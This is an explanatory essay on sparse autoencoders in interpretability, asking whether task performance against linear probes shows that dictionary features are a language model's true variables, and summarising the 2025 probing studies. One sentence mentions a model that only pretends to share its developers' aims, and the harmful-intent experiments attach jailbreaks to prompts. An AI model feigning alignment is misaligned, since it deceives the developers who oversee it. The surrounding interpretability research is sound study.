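# What downstream task performance can and cannot show about whether sparse dictionary features are a model's true variables

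## Sparse features, probes and three separate claims

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It breaks that activity into many components, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many of the components have a meaning that a person can name, such as DNA sequences or legal terminology. From 2023 the method spread quickly through mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Much of the excitement came from the hope that the components were the variables the model computes with, and not just a useful description. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) credits Bricken and colleagues (2023) with the conjecture that a large enough SAE might recover a set of "true features".

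Researchers have no list of a language model's variables to compare SAE features against. They have therefore tested SAEs on practical tasks, mainly classifying texts by the model's activations, and compared them with probes, which are much simpler supervised linear classifiers. The SAEs mostly performed worse than the probes. How much this shows about the model's variables depends on which claim one started from, and three different claims are easily confused.

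### From activations to a dictionary

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called the activation and written $\mathbf{x}$. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, the activation has 2,304 entries, so one can picture it as an arrow in 2,304-dimensional space. Single neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

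The usual account of why this happens is superposition. Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), proposed that a network represents features of its input as directions in activation space, and that it can store more features than the space has dimensions. In symbols,

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \mathbf{f}_j,$$

where $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, the number $a_j \ge 0$ is the strength with which that feature is present, and $m$ is much larger than the number of dimensions $n$. For any one token nearly all the $a_j$ are zero.

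The idea depends on that last condition, that few features are present at once. More than $n$ directions cannot all be at right angles to each other in $n$ dimensions, so they overlap, and measuring one feature picks up a little of the others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of five features in a plane, with directions 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, measuring along the first returns 1.31, because the second adds cos 72°, about 0.31. A network can tolerate that error. But if all five were present at strength 1, they would sum to zero, and measuring along any of the directions would return 0.

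Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks and said it was unclear how much carries over to real ones. The formula may also be too narrow. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features may need several dimensions at once and do not reduce to separate directions.

An SAE tries to run the formula backwards, from $\mathbf{x}$ to the strengths and directions. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

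$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder measures the activation along many directions, adds an offset to each measurement, and applies a function $\sigma$ that, in the simplest design, sets every negative result to zero. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is one latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation: every active latent adds its own direction (a column of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$), scaled by how active it is. The full set of these directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over a large body of text:

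$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction of the activation, the sum over latents penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. Many newer designs drop the activity penalty and cap the number of active latents directly. For scale, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension of the activation, and let between 80 and 320 of them be active per token.

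If the superposition formula is right, the learned directions should ideally line up with the $\mathbf{f}_j$. Korznikov and colleagues call this a fundamental premise of the method. It has to be assumed because the loss compares the activation with its reconstruction and has no term for what the model's later layers do with $\mathbf{x}$.

### Dense probes, sparse probes and the AUC

To train a probe, someone labels prompts as, say, harmful or harmless, runs the model on them, and fits a classifier that predicts the labels from the activations. A dense probe is a linear classifier on the whole activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, so it needs no dictionary. It computes a score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$, with one trained weight for each entry of $\mathbf{x}$, and a high score means "harmful".

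A $k$-sparse probe may use only $k$ inputs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2023) used such probes to look for single neurons, or small groups of them, that fire when a feature is present. Later work replaced the neurons with SAE latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) follows the common method. It selects the $k$ latents whose average activations differ most between the positive and negative training examples, then fits an ordinary logistic regression on those latents alone.

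Suppose the task is to recognise French, with four prompts and an SAE of three latents (invented numbers):

| Prompt | French? | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | no | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Latent A averages 3 on the French prompts and 1 on the others, a difference of 2. The difference is 0 for B and 1.5 for C. With $k = 1$, the rule picks A.

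Researchers mostly grade the result by its AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a tie counts as half. The prompts in the table form four pairs of one French and one other prompt. Latent A ranks three of them correctly (5 over 0, 5 over 2, 1 over 0) and one incorrectly (1 against 2), so its AUC is 0.75. With $k = 2$ the rule adds C, and a classifier that subtracts C from A scores the French prompts 5 and 1 and the others 0 and −1, so its AUC is 1. A real study would compute the AUC on prompts held out from training.

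A poor choice of latents at the selection step can make a decent dictionary look bad. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses the mean-difference rule but notes that scaling each latent by its mean activity would be more robust, since a latent with values in the hundreds can otherwise rank first because of noise. The main alternative is to fit a penalised logistic regression on all the inputs and keep the $k$ with the largest weights. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested both rules on neurons and found that regression worked better at small $k$, but the mean-difference rule generally overtook it somewhere between $k = 5$ and $k = 10$. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried both kinds of rule on SAE latents in 2025 and saw little difference. The choice of rule therefore probably does not explain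 large performance gaps, though it could change the result of a close comparison.

### Useful, faithful, determined by the data

A dictionary has utility if it performs well on some practical task compared with other methods. It is faithful if its variables match those the model's computation uses. It is identifiable if the activations and the training objective determine it uniquely, up to trivial changes such as renumbering the latents (the formal version comes later). People who call a set of latents "the model's features" often mean all three at once, but any one can hold without the other two.

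A dictionary can be useful for a downstream task even if its features are not the model's true variables. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs while holding some of the weights at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on a sparse probing benchmark, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. When the frozen weights are the decoder directions, the dictionary performs nearly as well as a trained one even though it is a random draw. Nobody would call its features the model's own variables, since a second draw would give different ones.

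While preparing data to detect harmful requests, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE latents that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so the SAE had helped them find a flaw in the data. It would have been just as useful for this even if no later layer of the model used that latent.

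Faithfulness and identifiability are easier to see in a toy case. The Apollo Research essay *activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes a hypothetical model that represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Its later layers read colour and shape as two independent variables, so the faithful dictionary is {blue, red, square, circle}. Training an SAE with four latents will favour {blue square, red square, blue circle, red circle}, because that dictionary needs only one active latent per object, while the faithful one needs two.

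We can check this by computing the loss. Suppose the four colour and shape directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Both dictionaries reconstruct every object perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. For the faithful dictionary, the penalty per object is $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$. The other dictionary's directions also have length 1, but each points along the diagonal between a colour and a shape, so its penalty is $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, about $1.41\lambda$. Its loss is therefore lower for every positive $\lambda$.

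Here the training objective favours an unfaithful dictionary over the faithful one. Which of the two is more useful depends on the task. If the task is to spot blue squares with a single latent, and all four objects are equally common, the "blue" latent from one dictionary reaches an AUC of only 0.83 because it cannot tell a blue square from a blue circle, while the "blue square" latent from the other reaches 1. If the task is to spot blue things, "blue" reaches 1 and the best single latent of the other dictionary reaches 0.75. If the probe may use two latents, both dictionaries do both tasks perfectly. The scores therefore depend on the label and on $k$, the number of latents the probe may use, even though what the later layers read is the same in every case.

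### What "true variables" could mean

Researchers agree less than their vocabulary suggests about what a faithful explanation should be faithful to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object that researchers call a feature (single neurons, directions, elements of an SAE's dictionary and parts of a circuit) and attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. The phrase "a model's true variables" covers at least three ideas.

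One claim is that the strengths $a_j$ and directions $\mathbf{f}_j$ in the superposition formula really exist and generate the activations, so the task is to recover them. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this claim in *From superposition to sparse codes*, which also covers how the data are produced. In their account, hidden variables in the world, such as whether a scene contains an elephant, produce the data, and the network turns the data into activations. Under their assumptions, the activations are a linear function of the hidden variables, and sparse coding can recover those variables up to their order if they are sparse enough. They admit that positing such a generating process is "somewhat controversial" and liken it to positing a Platonic reality.

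Even where a generating variable exists, the model may not use it. The Apollo essay describes a network that computes some function of two numbers. In the training data the two numbers always fall on a complicated curve, but the network treats them as independent. Position along the curve accounts for all the variation in the activations, so a decomposition method could well find it, even though the network doesn't use it in its computation.

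Another idea, therefore, is that the true variables are the quantities that later layers read and use. The essay calls these features of the model, as opposed to features of the activations, and suggests defining them precisely by choosing the decomposition that gives the whole model the simplest causal graph, with the fewest links between variables. Its best example is a layer of ten neurons that together approximate $x^2$. The next layer reads only one direction in that ten-dimensional space, the one that carries $x^2$. Identifying that direction requires the next layer's weights, because the activations alone do not distinguish it from the other nine.

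This is the reading that matters for faithfulness, but it has its own problems. A variable in this sense need not correspond to anything a person would label. Lewis Smith, writing in a personal capacity in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives the example of a loop counter. A program may depend on it completely, yet it matches no property of the input or output, and one can only understand it by understanding the program. The human labels used to train a probe would not include it. Causal evidence is also less decisive than it sounds. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that editing a chosen subspace of the activations can change the model's behaviour exactly as intended and still mislead about how the model normally produces that behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a structure in activation space that both predicts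 a concept and is causally relevant to it, but warns that a structure meeting this definition may be only one of many for the same concept.

The most demanding idea is a set of basic units. Leask and colleagues call units canonical if they are unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (none breaks down into smaller ones). They present evidence that SAE latents do not meet this standard. When they trained a second SAE on the dictionary of a first, a latent for "Einstein" split into latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

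Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised the same doubt more broadly in 2025. They describe the hope that SAE latents capture "some canonical set of true concepts inside the model", judge current SAEs to be far from doing so, and say it is unclear to them whether such concepts exist at all. The essay on the strong feature hypothesis gives some reasons for this doubt. Ordinary concepts have no obvious bottom level, so it is unclear whether "dog" is basic, or "greyhound", or both. A system can also behave in line with a rule without representing that rule as a variable. For example, a chess program may always move its knights correctly by combining partial heuristics, with no component that represents how knights move.

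These reasons count most strongly against the idea of canonical units. They count less against the weaker idea, since later layers certainly act on something in the activations. But that something may not divide into discrete pieces, and if it doesn't, the question of whether a dictionary contains the right pieces has no clear answer.

### Why researchers turned to tasks

For a few years, researchers judged SAEs indirectly, by how accurately they rebuilt the activations at a given level of sparsity and how easily people or language models could describe what made their latents fire. Kantamneni and colleagues object that measures like reconstruction loss are easy to optimise and do not necessarily track understanding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, the DeepMind team reports that it spent much of a year improving reconstruction and learned little from this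 about whether SAEs give an interpretable view of a model. A perfect reconstruction would have been a great result, but nobody knew what to conclude from one that was somewhat better and still imperfect, because without a list of true features they could not convert the error into a number of features found or missed.

Researchers can test SAEs on a practical task without that list. Smith and colleagues looked for a task that they could describe without mentioning interpretability, that other people already cared about, and that had an objective score and a strong existing method to beat. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day support ambitious work, such as catching a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, they should already make something new possible. Kantamneni and colleagues argue similarly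 that a method that advances the understanding of networks should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake. They chose probing, across 113 datasets.

The two groups had different aims. Smith and colleagues had largely set aside the search for true concepts, considering a decent approximation good enough for many purposes, and wanted to know whether SAEs deserved further investment. A task score answers that question fairly directly. Kantamneni and colleagues present downstream performance as alternative evidence, in the absence of ground truth, on whether the concepts people read into SAEs are valid, which is closer to a question about faithfulness. Using the score this way requires assuming that a dictionary of the model's real variables would have outperformed the baselines. They leave that assumption open in their discussion of limitations, where they write that even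 a basis of "true" representations might give only a mild advantage over ordinary linear probing.

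## Why true features were expected to make better probes

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAE latents approximate the features a model actually uses, a probe on one or a few of them should capture only the concepts that matter most to the task, and so should keep working on unfamiliar data. A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can more easily fit accidental regularities in the training set. Kantamneni and colleagues appealed to inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favour some solutions over others when several fit the training data. They hoped that latents representing concepts would bias a probe towards the right solution.

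### The prediction as an argument

Written out in full, the reasoning needs at least five premises:

1. The latents are the model's variables.
2. The encoder reads those variables correctly, so a latent is active when its variable is present and inactive when it is absent.
3. The label depends on only a few of the variables.
4. A probe that may use only a few latents picks up true signal more readily than spurious cues.
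5. Training examples are scarce enough, or the test data different enough from them, for this to affect the score.

If all five hold, a sparse probe on the latents should outperform a dense probe.

The first two are separate because an SAE's decoder can contain the right directions while its encoder activates the wrong ones. Smith and colleagues had assumed that the label, "harmful intent", was a fairly simple logical expression of a few basic concepts. Some of these concepts, such as danger or violence, would help make a request harmful, while others, such as phrasing typical of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), would only accompany harmful requests.

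The premise about spurious cues depends on distinguishing noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a pattern that appears only in the training examples and fails even on new examples from the same source. A spurious correlation holds throughout that source but fails elsewhere, while true signal holds in both. The question marks in Smith and colleagues' harmless prompts were a spurious cue. They would have helped a probe on held-out prompts from the same data but misled it when someone asked a harmful question. More training data of the same kind gets rid of noise but not spurious correlations.

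*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a sparse probe on the true features should avoid relying on a cue that works only in training. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 with 3. The label depends only on feature 1. Because feature 1 always appears with feature 2 in training, a classifier on the whole activation can rely on cues that come with feature 2, and then misclassify inputs where feature 1 appears with feature 3. If the dictionary has a latent for feature 1, a probe limited to one latent can do no better than to use that latent.

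Kantamneni and colleagues expected the inductive bias to matter little with a large, balanced training set, so they also cut the number of examples to as few as 2, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. For eight tasks, they changed the test prompts, for example by switching the language. The dense probe must also score below perfect for another method to beat it.

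If the sparse probe still loses, at least one premise is false, but the loss does not show which. Only the first premise is about whether the dictionary is faithful, so a researcher can accept a negative result and still believe that the latents are the model's variables if they reject another premise. Smith and colleagues listed four ways their reasoning might have failed and guessed that the cause was a mixture of them.

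Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, pressed this point in the discussion of the DeepMind team's post. He expected that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable latents, with nothing missing, might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs or even about neural networks. A member of the team replied that a large gap did imply a failure to find the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck". Those two explanations have very different consequences for faithfulness, because if the model has no single concept of harmful intent, even a flawless dictionary could give worse probes than dense ones.

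### What the latents cannot add

For a given token, the encoder computes the latents $\mathbf{z}$ from the activation $\mathbf{x}$ and from nothing else. They therefore cannot contain information about the label that the activation lacks. The formal version of this is the data processing inequality. Write $I(\mathbf{x};y)$ for the mutual information between the activation and the label $y$, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label, in bits, from knowing the activation. Then

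$$I(\mathbf{z};y) \le I(\mathbf{x};y).$$

The proof splits the information in $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{z}$ together in two ways:

$$I(\mathbf{x};y) + I(\mathbf{z};y\mid\mathbf{x}) \;=\; I(\mathbf{z};y) + I(\mathbf{x};y\mid\mathbf{z}).$$

The second term on the left is what the latents add once the activation is known. It is zero because the activation determines the latents. The second term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

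Suppose again that the objects are blue and red squares and circles, all equally common, and that the label is "blue". An activation that distinguishes all four objects carries 1 bit about the label, the maximum possible. If an SAE has one latent for blue circles, another for red circles, and a third that responds identically to squares of either colour, its latents determine the label for circles but give no information about it for squares. They therefore carry half a bit about the label, and no classifier trained on them can recover the colour of a square.

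This inequality concerns the best possible predictor, but a probe is a very limited predictor. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. It measures how much seeing the input improves the best predictions that family can make. Under this definition, computation can "create usable information". For example, decrypting a message adds a great deal of usable information for any reader without unlimited computing power, though it would add none for a reader with it. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features computed from an input, which cannot create new information but can make existing information easier to use.

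An SAE can help a probe without adding information. Its encoder may transform activations so that a linear classifier can detect a pattern it otherwise could not. Pooling latents over many tokens may give the probe more evidence than a single activation does. Restricting the probe to a few latents may also help it find a good solution from fewer examples.

### A probe on latents is not a restricted dense probe

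In the same discussion, another commenter argued that latents hold less information than activations and are "basically linear", so that an SAE probe can learn only a subset of the functions open to a linear probe. The conclusion does not follow. With the simple encoder described earlier, the score of a probe on the latents is

$$\sum_j w_j \max(0,\ \mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_j) + c,$$

where $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the direction along which the encoder measures latent $j$. This function bends wherever a latent switches on or off. A dense probe's score, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$, has no bends, so it cannot reproduce such a function.

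A linear probe on a model's true features can separate classes that no linear probe on its dense activations can. Suppose a model represents French, Spanish and Italian by three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart. Each text has one of these features at strength 1 or none of them, and the label is "in one of the three languages". A linear rule on the true features classifies every text correctly by checking whether the three strengths add up to more than 0.5. In the plane, however, the positive examples surround the negative ones, which all sit at the origin, so no straight line separates them. Because the three directions sum to zero, a dense probe can score at most two of the languages above the origin, so its AUC is at most 0.67 if the languages are equally common. An SAE that measures along the three directions and sets negative results to zero has exactly one active latent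 for each positive example and none for the rest, so a probe that adds up the latents has an AUC of 1.

Superposition makes such cases possible. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature directions, as in the superposition formula. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can read each feature back. They show that the second requires many more dimensions. If $s$ of $m$ features can be active at once, a suitable nonlinear method can recover them all from a number of dimensions of order

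$$s\log(m/s), \quad\text{whereas linear probes need at least order}\quad \frac{s^2}{\log s}\log(m/s).$$

For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the two requirements at about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. They note that a typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two. These figures give only a rough sense of scale because they were calculated with the unknown constants in the formulas set to 1.

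There are also reasons to doubt that the encoder's nonlinearity helps much. The lower bound for linear probes assumes that they must read every feature accurately in every possible combination. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) shows that if linear decoding only has to succeed with high probability, a number of dimensions proportional to $s$ is enough. Garg and colleagues also find that adding an offset and an activation function to a linear probe does not significantly raise the number of features a model can store. One latent of a simple SAE is such a probe. The methods that achieve the smaller dimension requirement instead search for a sparse combination of all the features that explains each activation.

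A single latent can remove small amounts of interference, but the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this also shrinks the genuine values. In the earlier example of five features in a plane, subtracting 0.31 from every measurement and setting negative results to zero removes the false reading that a neighbour causes, but it also lowers a genuine reading of 1 to 0.69.

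The commenter's description fits a different kind of probe better. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, to see whether the SAE had kept the information relevant to the task. The score of such a probe is

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} + c = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x} + c - \mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}),$$

which is a dense probe's score minus whatever the direction $\mathbf{v}$ picks up from the reconstruction error. With a perfect reconstruction the two probes are identical. With an imperfect one the score is still not strictly linear in the activation, but all the nonlinearity comes from the SAE's errors. In terms of the latents, this probe is also much less free than an ordinary probe on all of them: the decoder directions tie their weights together, so it has only as many weights to choose as the activation has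 entries.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main comparison on the last token of each prompt. Smith and colleagues also tried max-pooling, which trains the probe on each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. This suits latents because they are usually inactive, so a strong activation on one dangerous phrase survives the pooling. The pooled latents can contain information that the last token's activation lacks without violating the data processing inequality, because they are computed from many tokens' activations. But a gain over a dense probe trained on only one token could then come entirely from the extra tokens. A fair baseline should use those tokens too, for instance through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

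### How many labelled examples each probe needs

Some learning theory supports the case for inductive bias. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) studied logistic regression with many irrelevant inputs. Adding a penalty on the weights to the training loss can help prevent overfitting. An L1 penalty, proportional to $\sum_i |w_i|$, tends to set many weights to exactly zero, while an L2 penalty, proportional to $\sum_i w_i^2$, keeps weights small but rarely makes them zero. Kantamneni and colleagues used L1 for their SAE probes and L2 for their dense logistic regression.

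Suppose there are $N$ inputs and some good classifier needs only $r$ of them. Ng proved that L1-regularised logistic regression will probably do almost as well as that classifier once the number of training examples reaches the order of

$$(\log N)\times(\text{a polynomial in } r \text{ and other quantities that do not depend on } N).$$

The L2 version is rotation-invariant, meaning that its predictions stay the same if all the training and test inputs are rotated in the same way. Ng proved that for any such method there is a problem with $N$-dimensional inputs in which the label depends only on whether one coordinate exceeds a threshold, yet the method needs at least on the order of $N/\varepsilon$ examples to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$. Because the method treats all directions alike, it gains nothing from the relevant direction being an axis and has to find it as if it could point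 anywhere in the $N$-dimensional space.

In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant input, the error rate of L1 regression stayed very low even with 1,000 inputs, while that of L2 regression rose quickly towards 50%.

On this account, an SAE supplies axes worth favouring. It learns them from a large amount of unlabelled text, so the probe does not have to find them from a small labelled set. Gemma 2 9B, the main model in both groups' experiments, has activations with 3,584 entries, and one of the SAE widths Kantamneni and colleagues used is 131,072 latents. The worst case for the dense probe is proportional to 3,584, while the bound for L1 regression on the latents grows with $\ln 131{,}072$, about 11.8. The dictionary has almost 37 times as many entries as the activation, but the logarithm is only 1.44 times as large (11.8 compared with 8.2). A wide dictionary therefore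 raises the L1 bound only slightly, as long as few of its latents are relevant. The worst case for an L2 probe on all 131,072 latents would be about 37 times as bad as the dense probe's.

We can't infer from the ratio of 3,584 to 11.8 that the sparse probe needs 300 times fewer examples, because both results leave out constants, and the polynomial in $r$ could outweigh the savings if the label needs 16 latents instead of one. The results also aren't directly comparable, since one gives a number of examples that is always enough for L1 regression and the other gives a number that rotation-invariant methods need on some specially chosen problem. In addition, Kantamneni and colleagues ran L1 regression only on the latents that the mean-difference rule picked, usually 16 or 128, rather than on the whole dictionary.

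That selection step itself gets slightly harder in a wider dictionary. If all the latents were irrelevant, and their mean differences were independent and normally distributed sampling noise, the largest difference among 3,584 latents would typically be about 3.7 standard errors from zero, and the largest among 131,072 about 4.6. To rank first, a relevant latent would need a larger difference than that.

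Ng's theorems assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. They give reason to expect sparse probes to do well when labels are scarce, but they do not cover shifted data. An L1 penalty does not favor the true signal over a spurious cue that has its own latent.

Dense probes can also learn much faster than the worst case suggests. Ng points out that support vector machines, another rotation-invariant method, work well even in extremely high dimensions when a wide margin separates the classes. The margin has to be wide relative to the overall spread of the data. The simulations were hard for L2 regression because every irrelevant input added to the spread without widening the margin. A classical bound covers the perceptron, an early linear classifier that is also rotation-invariant. If all activations lie within distance $R$ of the origin, and a flat boundary through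 the origin separates the classes with a margin of $\gamma$, the perceptron makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ mistakes during training. The bound doesn't depend on the number of entries in the activation, so if $R$ is ten times $\gamma$, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes with either 3,584 entries or three million.

A language model's activations may well be this favourable for some labels. Whether a text is French, for example, could shift the activation by a large amount relative to its other variation. If that other variation is also concentrated in a few directions, a dense probe faces far fewer than 3,584 effective dimensions. Kantamneni and colleagues take advantage of this possibility in one of their baselines, which runs the regression only on the directions in which the activations vary most. The fewer examples a dense probe needs, the narrower the range of training-set sizes in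 which a sparse probe could outperform it, even with a perfect dictionary.

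## What the comparisons with probes found

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the prediction on 113 tasks, and Smith and colleagues tested it in depth on one. In both studies dense probes did better than SAE probes. Two other teams had reported that SAEs did better, and differences in the information each team gave the baseline explain much of the disagreement.

### Does an SAE add anything to the methods already available?

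In a study presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately included tasks on which they expected probes to struggle. The tasks include predicting whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence logically follows from another, whether a place is in Manhattan, and whether an athlete plays basketball. Another 21 tasks concern a fixed two-word phrase, such as "credit card". Prompts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the test sets average 1,945 examples.

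The researchers applied five baseline methods to the last token's activation in Gemma 2 9B:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the directions in which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which labels a prompt according to the most similar training prompts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

The SAE probes were all logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a collection published by Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents.

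Kantamneni and colleagues then asked what a practitioner would gain from adding SAE probes to the five baselines. For each dataset, they trained every available method and chose the one with the highest validation AUC. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with the SAE probes added, then compared the test AUCs of the two chosen methods. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test, with the SAE probes as the new arrows.

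The procedure prevents a mistake the researchers had made earlier. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the study's two lead authors, describes how SAE probes at first seemed to do better than other probes on some very noisy datasets. At that stage, the researchers were comparing the best test scores from each kind of probe. When they had to choose a method by its validation score instead, they could not reliably pick the better one, and they concluded that the earlier advantage was probably luck.

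Validation scores are noisy too. With 1,024 labelled examples, the researchers trained on 80% and validated on the remaining 205 or so. If a classifier's true AUC is 0.9 and the classes are balanced, an AUC measured on 205 examples has a standard error of about 0.02. Some of that error cancels when two methods are scored on the same examples, but a slightly worse method can still score higher.

With plentiful, balanced training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks because it scored best on validation data, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The fall came entirely from those 14 tasks, since the procedure chose the same baseline on the other 99 whether or not SAE probes were available. Kantamneni and colleagues admit that adding several SAE probes at once gives more chances for a lucky validation score. But when they compared SAE probes with logistic regression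 directly, without the selection step, logistic regression still had the higher average in every regime.

Many of the tasks left little room for improvement. Last-token logistic regression reached a test AUC of 1.000, to three decimals, on "credit card" and on "social security", so an SAE probe can at best tie this baseline there. On a set of true-or-false questions about common sense, the same baseline reached only 0.695, which left plenty of room for improvement.

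On almost every dataset, the test AUC kept rising as the probe used more latents, mostly without a sharp jump, which the argument for sparse probes did not predict. If a label depended on three variables and each had its own latent, the AUC should have levelled off after about three latents. Either most of these labels depend on many of the model's variables, or the dictionary spreads each relevant variable over many latents.

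All the main comparisons used layer 20, the best layer on average for the baselines. A commenter on the post objected that this choice favours dense probes. If the model represents a concept in a few features at some other layer, a dense probe can still work at layer 20 by combining many weakly related directions, but a probe on a few latents can't. The reply was that this is true but probably doesn't make a big difference.

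### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

Ng's theorems gave the most reason to expect SAE probes to win when training data is scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 20 training-set sizes, and adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average result at any of them. This was true even though the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe when several methods had perfect validation scores, which often happened with only a few examples. With two examples, however, there is almost no basis for selecting latents, because any two prompts differ in many ways unrelated to the label.

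They found the same when they varied the share of positive examples. The procedure chose SAE probes on as many as 40 datasets, depending on the regime and setting, so the result is not due to SAE probes being chosen too rarely.

For mislabelled data they dropped the selection procedure, since a practitioner with corrupted labels has corrupted validation data too. They compared logistic regression with one SAE probe that used 128 latents. The SAE probe did better on many individual datasets but worse on average, and its performance did not decline more slowly as they flipped more labels. When they flipped half of the labels at random, the labels carried no information for any method to learn.

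The shifted-data test covered eight tasks, each with 300 test examples. The researchers changed the language of the prompts in three tasks. In three others, they altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The last two tested judgments of grammar and entailment, using unusually hard examples from an existing collection. Logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probe. One latent for "living room", for example, did not respond to the French phrase.

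This test is smaller and weaker than the others. The researchers chose an SAE with about 114 active latents per token because descriptions of its latents were available. They also had an SAE of the same width with 193, and they had found that SAEs with more active latents made better probes, so a better SAE might have narrowed the gap.

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the tests with plentiful, scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled training data on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from a different research group. SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets but not overall. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant, even though researchers had improved how well SAEs reconstruct activations over that period.

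### Detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful intent because they thought SAEs might have an advantage there. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 prompts from other sources for the out-of-distribution test.

They made the task harder in two ways. They attached jailbreaks to harmful prompts, using four kinds for training and two others for the final test. They also wrapped harmful-looking text in harmless requests, which a probe that reacted only to alarming words would get wrong. In training, for instance, the user might ask how many words the text contained, and in the final test, might ask for it in capital letters.

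The dense probe was nearly perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. An SAE probe could hardly do better, so the experiment could only show whether SAE probes came close. Smith and colleagues had decided beforehand that coming close in a different way would be a good sign.

Probes on a single latent did much worse than the dense probe and could not fit the training set. Probes on five or more latents nearly matched the dense probe, and those on about 20 classified new prompts from the training distribution almost perfectly. Out of distribution, they did distinctly worse while the dense probe still performed well, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

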